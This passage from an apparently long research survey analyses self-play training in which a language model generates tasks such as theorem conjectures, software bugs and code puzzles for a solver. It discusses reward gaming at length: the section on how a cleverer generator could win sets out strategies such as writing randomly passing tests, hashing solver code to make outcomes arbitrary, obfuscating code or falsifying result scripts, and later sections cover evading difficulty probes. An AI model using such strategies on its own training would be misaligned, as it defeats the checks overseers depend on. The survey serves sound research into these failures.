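Diversity reaches its maximum of 1 when q and π match, meaning the short walk already covers the network as evenly as a long one. If each solver in the example trains equally on its six theorems, the first has a diversity of about 0.53 and the second about 0.97. Chen and Li prove that if a solver masters most of its training theorems, high diversity guarantees a large number of theorems within τ steps.

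Chen and Li use this measure to design a better generator, which favours neighbours of a theorem that lead to different parts of the network rather than choosing among them at random. For example, suppose theorems form clusters of 100, and each theorem has 99 links inside its cluster and one to each of four other clusters. A random step leaves the cluster about 4% of the time, while the improved generator leaves it about 80% of the time. The proof covers only networks with a very regular structure, though they expect the method to help in other clustered networks.

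Chen and Li's method would be difficult to apply directly, because the generator needs a list of each theorem's neighbours, and whether two theorems are neighbours depends on how a whole class of solvers performs on them. The theory also leaves out much of what makes conjectures useful in practice. The generator doesn't adapt to what is difficult for the current solver, and it works from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" into the conjecture that X implies Z. Chen and Li present no experiments with trained models.

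The measure also gives no extra weight to the target theorems. A generator that spread its conjectures evenly over all of mathematics would score well, even if its designers only wanted better proofs about triangles. STP's reweighting comes closer to what they need because it compares the conjectures with the theorems the solver has yet to prove.

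## Software bugs and tool tasks that are hard for the wrong reasons

A generator of software bugs can start from a real program that already works, whereas a theorem generator has to invent its tasks. The bug generator breaks something, the solver tries to repair it, and the program's tests check whether the repair worked. Impossible tasks are less of a worry than in mazes because the original code shows that a repair exists, much as Alice's moves showed that her undo tasks were possible. But the generator can break a program in many ways that no programmer would, and the solver may end up practicing on those.

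### Breaking a real repository

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to play both roles. Each round starts from a repository, the full set of files in a software project.

1. The generator explores the repository, works out how to run its tests, and writes a patch that introduces a bug.
2. It writes a second patch that deletes or weakens some of the tests that would catch the bug.
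3. A program checks that the bug is real and reproducible.
4. The solver receives the broken code. Its only description of the problem is the set of test changes that would undo the second patch.
5. The program restores the original test files and runs them. The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

The checks in step 3 require that enough tests pass before the bug and enough fail after it, and that the bug changes a minimum number of files. Another check restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, the program rejects the bug, because the change to that file may be padding. This check probably also rejects some good bugs, because if every failing test depends on the same two broken files, restoring only one of them won't make any test pass.

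The generator's reward depends on p, the solve rate over about eight attempts:

- −1 if the bug fails a check
- −0.8 if p is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8p otherwise

The reward is 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs in one of eight attempts, and 0.1 for a bug that it repairs in four. Aiming for very low solve rates is risky because all eight attempts may fail, so the average reward is highest for bugs that the solver repairs about a quarter of the time.

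This training raised a 32B model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than one trained on human-written issues and tests from the same repositories.

### One-line bugs

The quality of the bugs depended heavily on the instructions. When Wei and colleagues asked the generator only to introduce bugs, it tended to make superficial one-line edits, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`. They also tried telling it to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable, so that the solver had to rebuild what was missing. In a third version, they told it to search the project's history for old fixes and improvements and undo them, which brings back real mistakes that programmers had made.

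The simple instruction led to the lowest score on real issues. Removing code led to a higher score, and a random mix of removal and history led to the highest. The system also turned failed repairs into new tasks by giving the solver its own broken code to fix.

The one-line bugs may not have been a case of gaming. The reward was the same under all three instructions, and it was −0.8 for a bug that the solver always repairs, so the generator had no incentive to write very easy bugs. A language model may simply tend to make small edits when asked for a bug. To establish gaming, Wei and colleagues would need to show that these edits became more common and received higher rewards as training went on.

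Another experiment suggests that the generator's reward had little effect of any kind. Wei and colleagues replaced it with one that ignored the solver and gave 1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other. The original reward did better, but the difference was largely negligible. They suspect that one noisy number per bug gives the generator too little information about what makes a bug suitably hard. *Absolute Zero* also gained little from rewarding its generator, so in both systems the checks and the generator's starting material seem to matter more than the reward's formula for difficulty.

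Wei and colleagues also tried having the model describe its bugs in ordinary English, as a user would report them. The descriptions copied the tests, made little sense and converged on identical patterns, so the solver receives only the tests.

### How a cleverer generator could win

Wei and colleagues also work out how a more capable generator could earn the highest possible reward while teaching the solver nothing. If it could edit the tests, it could write one that passes at random a quarter of the time. It would then earn about 0.37 per bug indefinitely, whatever the solver did.

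Even if tests had to give the same result every time, a generator could make success arbitrary. It could write a test that computes its result from the exact text of the solver's code, so that the same code always gets the same result but two different repairs get unrelated ones. If the tests are fixed, the generator could hide the random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that nobody could find it.

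Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files, which blocks the simplest version of this exploit. But the generator also writes the script that reads the test results, and it could in principle make that script return a random verdict.

A generator with less freedom could still settle on one kind of task and adjust a single setting. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where adding digits keeps the solve rate at the desired level however much the solver improves. A bug generator could do the same by hiding one type of bug in increasingly confusing code, or by chaining several moderately hard bugs so that the solver has to fix them all.

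Wei and colleagues don't report seeing any of these strategies, and they doubt that a model would find the cleverest ones unless it understood its own training setup. But they conclude that the generator shouldn't become very good at this game. They recommend tying it to large amounts of real code and keeping it close to its original instructions.

### Valid bugs that nobody repairs

Even when injected bugs are valid, the solver may have nothing to learn from most of them. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave their solver four attempts at each of 63 valid bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded every time on 3. Only the other 13, about a fifth, produced the mix of successes and failures that the usual training method needs.

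At least 17 of the 47 bugs that the solver failed to repair were solvable, since a stronger model repaired each of them at least once in four attempts. After brief training on the stronger model's repairs, the solver began to succeed some of the time on three of the five bugs that Liang and colleagues retested. Four attempts are also very few. A solver that can repair a bug a quarter of the time will still fail four times in a row 32% of the time.

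Liang and colleagues therefore use the stronger model, which they call the teacher, to decide which bugs earn the generator a reward. A bug qualifies if the solver always fails to fix it but the teacher succeeds at least twice in four attempts. The solver then learns from the teacher's repair. A bug also qualifies if the solver has mixed results and the teacher does better. This method resembles PAIRED, except that the teacher has already trained elsewhere, so it can have skills that the solver did not learn from its own tasks.

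The comparison is noisy with so few attempts. If a bug's tests passed at random half the time for both models, then about 30% of the time the solver would get mixed results and the teacher would do better than the solver.

After two further rounds of training, the SWE-growth solver's score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 27.7% to 31.7%. Liang and colleagues' own version of Self-play SWE-RL reached 29.1%, or 29.9% when it also learned from the teacher's repairs. SWE-growth's 1.8-point lead over the higher of these scores suggests that choosing bugs by the gap between the two models helps, though each score varied by more than a point when they repeated the evaluation. Training on the teacher's repairs without self-play gave 30.8% but lowered the score on a separate test of command-line tasks from 11.0% to 9.8%, while SWE-growth raised that score to 17.2%.

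### Drift away from real bugs

A bug can be valid and suitably hard but unlike anything a programmer would write. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether self-play drifts towards such bugs. Their generator may edit a correct Python function in any way, as long as the result runs and fails a test. It earns a reward of 1 if the solver's success rate over four attempts is between 25% and 75%, which means at least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails.

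The solver's test set had 127 programming tasks, each with four different bugs. People wrote one bug and made another by editing a language model's faulty program. The other two were mistakes that language models made while trying to solve the task. The table gives the percentage of bugs repaired.

| | Human bugs | Human-edited model bugs | Qwen-7B's mistakes | gpt-oss-20b's mistakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
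| Before training | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Fixed generator | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Plain self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

This table shows plain self-play improving by 5.4 points at repairing human bugs, although Choi and colleagues conclude that it gets worse. Their evidence for drift comes from elsewhere in the paper, where the repair rate on realistic bugs rises and then falls during training, most of all for human bugs. In a separate comparison, plain self-play scores only 31.7% on human bugs, about half the figure in the main table.

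The difference may come from how they chose which version of each model to test. They chose using realistic bugs from all four sources, which would favour a version saved before the decline. If so, plain self-play did drift, but someone with a small set of real bugs could limit the damage by stopping training early.

In the separate comparison, plain self-play did no better when the generator and solver were two different models. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward, rather than the shared model, causes the drift.

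Choi and colleagues collected 900 reference bugs to anchor self-play, drawn from the same four sources but from different tasks than those in the test. The solver practises on some of these bugs. The generator earns a small bonus when its edit is closer than usual to the nearest reference bugs, as measured by an embedding model. Practice on the reference bugs alone raised the average from 29.1 to 29.5, and the bonus alone raised it to 30.9, but the two together raised it to 36.1.

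Most of this gain is on mistakes made by language models. On human bugs, anchoring added 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 bugs. Anchoring clearly helped the solver with the kinds of bug in the reference set, but the solver's final scores are weak evidence of whether anchoring prevented a decline on human bugs.

Restricting the generator to a fixed set of code changes did not help. That version averaged about 23%, below the untrained model. But Wei and colleagues got better results by restricting their generator to removing code and undoing old fixes. A restriction probably helps only if the edits it allows are good practice for the target tasks.

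### Rewarding the direction of learning

Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, argue that many hard repair tasks "are hard for irrelevant reasons", such as requiring specialist knowledge that the solver has no use for elsewhere. Their system first has a language model read records of the solver's past attempts and write notes on its recurring weaknesses. The generator uses these notes to decide what kind of bug to introduce. After a bug passes the validity checks, the reward is

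R = V × cos(g, G),

where V is 1 for a valid task and 0 for any other. As in *CompassPlay*, g is the direction in which training on the task would move the solver's parameters. G is the average direction for 100 validation tasks, a separate set of trusted software tasks on which the solver never trains. The cosine is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

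The formula comes from a standard approximation. After a small training step of size η on the task, performance on the validation tasks changes by about

η × |g| × |G| × cos(g, G),

where |g| and |G| are the lengths of the vectors. Xiao and colleagues drop |g| because tasks that involve long patches tend to have long vectors whether or not they are useful. Suppose G is (1, 0), a small task has g = (1, 0) and a sprawling one has g = (3, 4). The full formula favours the sprawling task by 3 to 1, while the cosine favours the small one by 1 to 0.6. In their experiments, the cosine led to a score of 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the version that includes length led to 49.4%.

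They also compared the cosine with rewards based on difficulty. The 9B model scored 42.6% before training.

| Generator's reward | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Failure, 1 − p | 47.4% |
| 1 − 2·abs(p − ½) | 48.2% |
| Bell curve peaking at p = ½ | 48.8% |
| Cosine | 50.4% |
| Cosine multiplied by a bell curve | 50.6% |

The ranking of the rewards fits Xiao and colleagues' argument, but the differences are small. The cosine reward beat the best difficulty reward by eight tasks out of 500 (1.6 points) and the failure reward by fifteen. Wei and colleagues put the typical standard error of a comparison on this benchmark at about 2 points, so the 1.6-point gap could easily be chance. *CompassPlay*'s similar advantage on coding benchmarks makes a real effect more likely. The model still gained 4.8 points with the plain failure reward, compared with 7.8 with the cosine. Removing the notes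 on the solver's weaknesses lowered the score to 46.2%, a larger drop than any change of reward caused.

The evidence that hard tasks are often hard for irrelevant reasons is weaker still. Xiao and colleagues report that tasks chosen under the bell-curve reward were often bugs involving obscure library details, which the solver sometimes fixed by luck. They report that the cosine reward led to more common mistakes, such as loops that run one step too far or arguments in the wrong order, but they give no counts for either. A fairer test would be for someone to sort a few hundred tasks into these kinds without knowing which reward had chosen each one.

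Their account of how the cosine handles difficulty also has a gap. They write that trivial and impossible tasks automatically score low because their gradients are close to zero. But the cosine ignores the gradient's length, so a tiny gradient in the right direction scores as high as a large one. Only a gradient of exactly zero has no direction. A bug that the solver fixes in seven of eight attempts could therefore score close to the maximum.

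Xiao and colleagues instruct their generator to introduce exactly one mistake in one file, with as small an edit as possible. Wei and colleagues had blamed superficial one-line edits for their weakest results. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, which used the same 9B model for both systems, theirs scored 50.4% and Wei and colleagues' Self-play SWE-RL scored 47.0%. This suggests that small edits can be good practice if the generator puts them where the solver is weak.

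### Could the generator overfit the validation set?

The solver never trains on the 100 validation tasks, but the generator's reward depends on them, so information about them reaches the solver through the bugs it practises on. Copying like that in *CompassPlay*'s theorem experiments would be harder here, because the generator receives only its bugs' scores and never sees the validation tasks. It could still learn to favour the kinds of mistake that happen to be common in those tasks. Xiao and colleagues note that the common mistakes the cosine favoured "appear frequently in the validation set". The reward should favour such mistakes if the set is representative, but otherwise favouring them would be the start of overfitting.

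The target direction, G, is also uncertain. When Xiao and colleagues estimated it twice from separate attempts at the same tasks, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.61. If their errors are independent, each estimate has a correlation of about 0.78 with the true direction, and a generator could learn the errors as well as the signal. The correlation between estimates fell to 0.34 and the score to 49.2% with 20 validation tasks, and they rose to 0.74 and 50.6% with 200. Recomputing G after each round of 12,000 tasks limits how long the generator trains on one set of errors. Keeping the first estimate throughout lowered the score by 1.4 points.

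The results on other benchmarks are evidence against severe overfitting. The solver gained 7.0 points on SWE-bench Lite and 5.6 on SWE-bench Pro, and the validation tasks came from neither. It also gained 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, though that is only four more tasks. The solver may still have overfit mildly, improving everywhere but most on tasks like the 100 used for validation.

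A direct test for overfitting would be to set aside a second 100 tasks from the same source and track the solver's score on both sets. The generator would be overfitting if the score rose more on the first set than on the second. Xiao and colleagues don't report such a test, but they list dependence on the choice of validation tasks as a limitation.

The reward also provides little guidance on how to reach tasks on which the solver has made no progress, because a validation task contributes nothing to G if every attempt at it earns the same reward. Partial credit for fixing some of the failing tests makes identical rewards less common, but it does not remove the problem.

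### Tool tasks with a quality filter

Tasks for tool-using agents have a similar problem, although they don't start from a repository of working code. A task might ask the solver to book a flight by calling a booking program with the right details, and a hidden answer contains the correct call. Suppose the request is for a flight to London, with no airport specified, and the hidden answer has Heathrow. If the solver chooses Heathrow half the time and Gatwick half the time, the task appears to have the ideal difficulty.

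Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, write that rewarding a generator only for medium difficulty often leads it to invent ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. Their generator earns 1 − 2|p − ½| only if the task passes a quality filter, and nothing otherwise. It works from "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions, examples and checking programs for one kind of task. The filter has three parts:

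- The task must have the required format.
- The skill's own checking programs must accept the hidden answer.
- The solver's most common answer, over several attempts, must match the hidden answer.

With eight attempts, the filter in the last condition cuts the London task's average reward from about 0.73 to about 0.23. Heathrow now has to win the vote outright, which happens about 36% of the time. A sound task that the solver gets right half the time still averages about 0.72 if the solver's wrong answers are all different.

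But if the solver makes the same mistake every time it is wrong, a sound task also earns only 0.23. If the solver makes that mistake three-quarters of the time, the task passes the filter only about 3% of the time. The filter therefore removes many tasks that would correct a firm misconception, which may be the ones the solver most needs. It counts consistent errors against the task, much as Mead and colleagues' rule did with mazes the solver had never completed.

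*Skill Self-Play* reports gains of up to 42.9 points on tool use and 12.0 on logic puzzles, and better results than self-play without skills. With one 4B model, self-play without skills failed to produce any valid logic puzzles. This shows that a generator without guidance can write ill-posed tasks. It doesn't show that the reward for difficulty caused them, because the model may have been unable to write valid puzzles before training. Testing that would require training two generators with the same skills, one rewarded for difficulty alone and one with the filter as well, and counting the ill-posed tasks each produced as training went on.

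## Rewarding predicted difficulty: a generator that settled on one topic

Most of the rewards and filters described so far require the solver to attempt every candidate task several times. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, for example, does this through all 15 rounds of training. This takes much longer when the tasks are software bugs, because one attempt can take tens of minutes. At 20 minutes each, three attempts on each of 256 bugs take 256 hours of solver time for a single update of the generator.

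In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf and colleagues replace those attempts with a prediction. Their method, PROPEL, uses the output of a probe as the generator's reward. The probe is a small classifier that predicts a task's difficulty from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads the task.

### How PROPEL works

The method has six steps for mathematics questions and code puzzles. The code puzzles are Absolute Zero's induction puzzles, in which the solver must write a program that fits some examples and a short message.

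1. A generator writes a set of tasks, and the solver attempts each one eight times.
2. A program labels a task positive if the solver succeeded in one, two or three of the eight attempts, and negative otherwise.
3. A frozen language model, Qwen3.5-4B, reads each task. The program records the activations of one layer and condenses them into a single list of numbers.
4. The probe learns to predict the label from that list.
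5. A trainable copy of the same language model writes new tasks. An invalid task earns −0.2, and a valid one earns the probe's score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator, and the solver does not run at all.
6. After training, the real solver attempts a sample of the new tasks eight times each, which shows how many fall in the band.

The band covers solve rates from 12.5% to 37.5%, well below the 50% at which p(1 − p) is highest. A task with a true solve rate of 25% falls in the band 79% of the time, compared with only 36% for a task with a true solve rate of 50%. A task that asked the solver to guess the suit of a card, with a 25% chance of success, would therefore score very well, but Wolf and colleagues require their code puzzles to be deterministic.

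### Why the probe reads a frozen model

The idea of using a probe as a reward comes from *Features as Rewards*, in which Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to correct its own factual errors. They estimate that 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with a large model checking every correction, compared with about $3,800 with their probes.

PROPEL ran its probes on a frozen copy of the model because a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it. If the probes read the generator's own activations, training could raise the reward by changing those activations without improving the tasks. With a frozen copy, the same text always gets the same score, so the generator has to write different text to get a higher one.

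The generator can still find text that the probe overrates. Prasad and colleagues report that learning the intended behaviour was easier for their model than evading the probe, but they add that further optimization might change this.

PROPEL's probes are also weak. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on frontier tasks and on all others, was between 59% and 66%, where chance is 50%. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which tested simpler predictors on 17 benchmarks, found a rank correlation with true difficulty of at most 0.19 when similar tasks were available for training, and at most 0.14 on a benchmark the predictor had not seen. As a generator trains, its tasks keep moving away from those its probe learned from, which probably makes prediction harder.

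### The gain on code puzzles

The table shows results on code puzzles for two solvers, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Self-BLEU uses BLEU to compare the generated tasks with one another, so a higher value means more repetitive text. The last column gives the share of tasks on the most common topic.

| Solver and generator's reward | Frontier tasks | Valid tasks | Self-BLEU | Largest topic |
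|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained generator | 10.1% | 66.5% | 0.711 | 32% |
| 3B, real solver outcomes | 14.0% | 90.7% | – | – |
| 3B, one probe | 20.0% | 90.9% | 0.809 | 74% |
| 3B, lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 83.5% | 0.714 | 69% |
| 3B, second probe trained on mistakes | 15.3% | 84.0% | 0.693 | 32% |
| 7B, untrained generator | 5.3% | 67.5% | 0.720 | 29% |
| 7B, one probe | 12.6% | 88.3% | 0.734 | 67% |
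| 7B, lower score of two probes | 9.8% | 84.6% | 0.700 | 54% |

With one probe, the share of frontier tasks roughly doubled for both solvers. These figures come from the solvers' actual attempts, so the gain in difficulty does not depend on the probe being right.

Part of the increase in the 3B solver's overall frontier share comes from the generator writing fewer invalid puzzles. Among valid puzzles alone, the share rose from 15% to 22%. If it had stayed at 15%, the higher validity alone would have raised the overall share from 10.1% to about 13.8%.

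The generator achieved almost exactly that when Wolf and colleagues rewarded it with real solver outcomes. It learned to write valid puzzles, but those puzzles were hardly more likely to be at the frontier than before. One reason may be that the real signal is sparse, since only about a tenth of the untrained generator's puzzles are at the frontier. If this run compared puzzles in groups of four, as PROPEL does, then about 65% of the early groups contained no frontier puzzle and gave the generator no information about difficulty. The probe gives every valid puzzle a graded score, so even a weak probe can supply more usable information per step.

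The run with real outcomes used 53,664 solver attempts, and Wolf and colleagues count 22,592 for PROPEL. Their count seems low. It equals eight attempts on each of the probe's training puzzles, which make up 80% of the 3,530 in its balanced data set. It apparently leaves out the puzzles held back for testing, and probably also the negative examples dropped to balance the set. If 15% of valid puzzles are at the frontier, finding the 1,765 positive examples would take about 93,000 attempts. PROPEL might then save no solver attempts in a single training run, although several generators could share one probe.

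Such sharing seems possible. Wolf and colleagues used the same probe to train Mistral-7B, a generator from a different family, and its share of frontier code puzzles rose from 5.2% to 9.6%. Its share of correctly formatted puzzles rose by almost the same factor, from 39.6% to 67.4%, so most of the gain may again come from producing more valid puzzles.

Using the probe to filter an untrained generator's puzzles would be simpler than training a generator on the probe's predictions, and might work about as well. If the probe is right 65% of the time on both frontier and non-frontier puzzles, about 25% of the puzzles it approves would be frontier tasks. Filtering would discard about 60% of the valid puzzles, but puzzles take little compute to write, and no generator would be learning to exploit the probe.

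### Sorting, in many wordings

Sorting was the trained generator's most common topic for the 3B solver, accounting for about 74% of its puzzles. The paper's examples include the two shortest puzzles that the solver got right in two of eight attempts. One program sorts a list, computes running totals and returns the last total. This is the sum of the list, so sorting doesn't change the result. The other program sorts a list and splits it into halves. When the length is even, it adds the halves back together, which again gives the sum.

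A 3B solver evidently finds such puzzles hard, but perhaps for a poor reason, since it could ignore most of the description and solve each one with one line of code. These puzzles are the shortest examples, so they may be simpler than most.

A generator can double its number of frontier tasks and still write fewer of them outside its largest topic. If the share of frontier tasks is the same in every topic, the untrained generator writes about 69 frontier tasks outside its largest topic per thousand puzzles, and the trained one writes about 53. For the 7B solver's frontier tasks, the number rises only from 37 to 41.

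Measures of repeated wording can miss this change. For the 7B solver, the largest topic grew from 29% to 67%, while Self-BLEU rose from 0.720 to 0.734, which is within the variation between runs. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in mathematics questions and call it the diversity illusion.

On mathematics questions in PROPEL, the wording became slightly more repetitive for the 7B solver, but the largest topic shrank from 61% to 52%. For the 3B solver, the largest topic grew from 61% to 75%. Topic collapse is common under this reward but not inevitable. Yang and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) measures neither novelty nor variety of meaning. They recommend also tracking other statistics, including the distribution of solve rates and how often proposals are rejected as invalid or as near-duplicates.

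The share of the largest topic is a crude measure, because it depends on how broadly someone defines a topic and ignores how the other tasks are spread. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) uses a finer one. It groups about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 clusters by their embeddings and assigns each generated question to the nearest cluster. Questions from an untrained generator fell into 89 clusters, while those from a generator trained with R-Zero fell into 65. One of those 65 clusters held 951 questions, almost all about whether one polynomial is divisible by another.

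### Software bugs

Wolf and colleagues used a 27B model both to generate software bugs and to repair them. The solver attempted each bug three times, and the band contained bugs that it repaired in one or two of those attempts. The share of bugs in the band rose from 21.8% to 26.6% on the 11 repositories used to train the generator, and from 9.8% to 19.6% on 11 others.

| How often the solver repaired the bug | Before training | After training |
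|---|---|---|
| Every time | 72% | 20% |
| Some of the time | 10% | 20% |
| Never | 18% | 61% |

Bugs that the solver always repaired became much rarer, but most of the bugs that replaced them were ones it never repaired. Some of these probably belong in the band, because a solver that can repair a bug a quarter of the time will fail three straight attempts 42% of the time. Still, the generator seems to have learned mainly to avoid easy bugs, and it often made them too hard.

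The results also come from a single training run and few bugs. On the unfamiliar repositories, 6 of 61 bugs fell in the band before training and 29 of 148 did after. If training had made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 9% of the time. The smaller gain on the training repositories could easily be chance.

### Staying close to the starting model

The standard protection against collapse is the KL penalty, which Kuba and colleagues used to discourage gibberish. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain why it may not be enough. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible generator writes task x with a probability proportional to

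π_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β),

where π_ref(x) is the starting model's probability of writing x and R(x) is the reward. Small differences in reward therefore become exponential differences in probability.

Suppose sorting starts at 30% of the output and sorting puzzles score 0.1 higher than all others. With β = 0.05, the value Wolf and colleagues chose for code, sorting ends up at 76%. It would reach 54% with β = 0.1 and 98% with β = 0.02. Training may stop before sorting reaches these shares, but the direction fits their results. A mathematics run with β = 0.02 collapsed completely, and stronger penalties reduced both the concentration on one topic and the share of frontier tasks.

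By this calculation, even a perfect probe would produce the same concentration if sorting puzzles really do land in the band slightly more often. The run with real solver outcomes could have tested this, but Wolf and colleagues give no topic shares for it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward a single outcome to the objective, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. Two topics with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 would then make up about 55% and 45% of the output. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good outputs that the starting model rarely writes. Either change could make a task generator's output more varied, but neither would correct a probe that overrates a topic.

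### Adding a second probe

Wolf and colleagues also trained generators on the lower score of two probes, so a puzzle had to score well on both. For the 7B solver, this reduced the largest topic's share from 67% to 54% while keeping the frontier share at 9.8%, compared with 5.3% for the untrained generator. For the 3B solver, the largest topic's share fell only from 74% to 69%, less than the variation between runs. Self-BLEU dropped almost to its starting value, so measuring only the wording would have missed the remaining concentration on one topic. Using the lower score does not correct mistakes that both probes make, and probes trained on similar labels can share mistakes.

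As a third remedy, Wolf and colleagues trained a second probe on the first probe's mistakes. They collected the valid puzzles that the first probe had rated highly but whose real solve rates lay outside the band, and used these as negative examples, together with valid puzzles from the topic that had taken over. The generator's reward was again the lower of the two probes' scores.

The largest topic's share returned to 32%, the same as before training, and 15.3% of the puzzles were at the frontier, which keeps about half of the first probe's gain. If frontier tasks are spread evenly over topics, as assumed earlier, about 104 of every thousand puzzles are frontier tasks outside the largest topic, twice as many as with the single probe. But this result comes from one run, and some of the improvement may come from training the second probe to reject sorting.

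The second probe was no better than the first when it was the only reward. The generator moved to very easy puzzles about manipulating text, which made up 99.9% of its valid output. The solver got 89% of all the generator's puzzles right in every attempt, and only 1.8% fell in the band. In a longer run with both probes, the generator might exploit a new weakness that they share, and detecting it would require more solver attempts.

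Mishra rewards variety itself. His reward multiplies a score for difficulty by

1 + 5·exp(−n/m),

where n is a running count of questions in the new question's cluster and m is the average count over all clusters. A question in an empty cluster earns about six times as much as an equally difficult one in a very crowded cluster. With this reward and a fresh copy of the solver as generator in each round, the questions reached 107 of the 128 clusters. The comparison favours the method somewhat, because the same clusters define both the reward and the measure of success.

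### Whether this is gaming

Wolf and colleagues call the collapse "a standard proxy-optimization failure", but PROPEL is not a demonstrated case of gaming by the test used here. A generator meets that test if its reward rises while the solver's performance on target tasks does not, and they report no results for a solver trained on the generated tasks. They mention that one group of repositories supplied bugs for fine-tuning a solver, but all their results are for a fixed solver.

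The probe is a proxy for the solve rate, and it partly worked, since real solve rates moved into the band. The solve rate is itself a proxy for how much the solver would learn, but whether it tracks learning remains untested. A generator that writes mostly sorting puzzles might still help a solver that is weak at sorting, or most of the practice might be wasted.

Results from other systems suggest that the lost variety matters, but they don't show how much. The generator that Sundaram and colleagues rewarded for even solve rates also lost most of its variety, and different training runs led to solvers of very different quality. *OpenSIR* (2025), which trains one model as both teacher and student, reports higher accuracy when the teacher is rewarded for diversity. In Mishra's experiments, the coverage reward alone raised the solver's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from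 79.6% to 80.5%, a gain of about four problems. With other settings of the same reward, the solver scored up to 1.3 points lower than without it.

Training the solver would also expose a weakness in PROPEL's probe. The probe learned from the solver as it was at the start, so it would keep rewarding sorting puzzles even after the solver could do them all, whereas a reward based on real attempts would fall. Wolf and colleagues leave adapting to a changing solver for future work. A first test could train separate copies of the 3B solver on equal numbers of puzzles from the untrained generator, the single-probe generator and the generator with the mistake-trained probe, then compare the copies on programming problems written by people.
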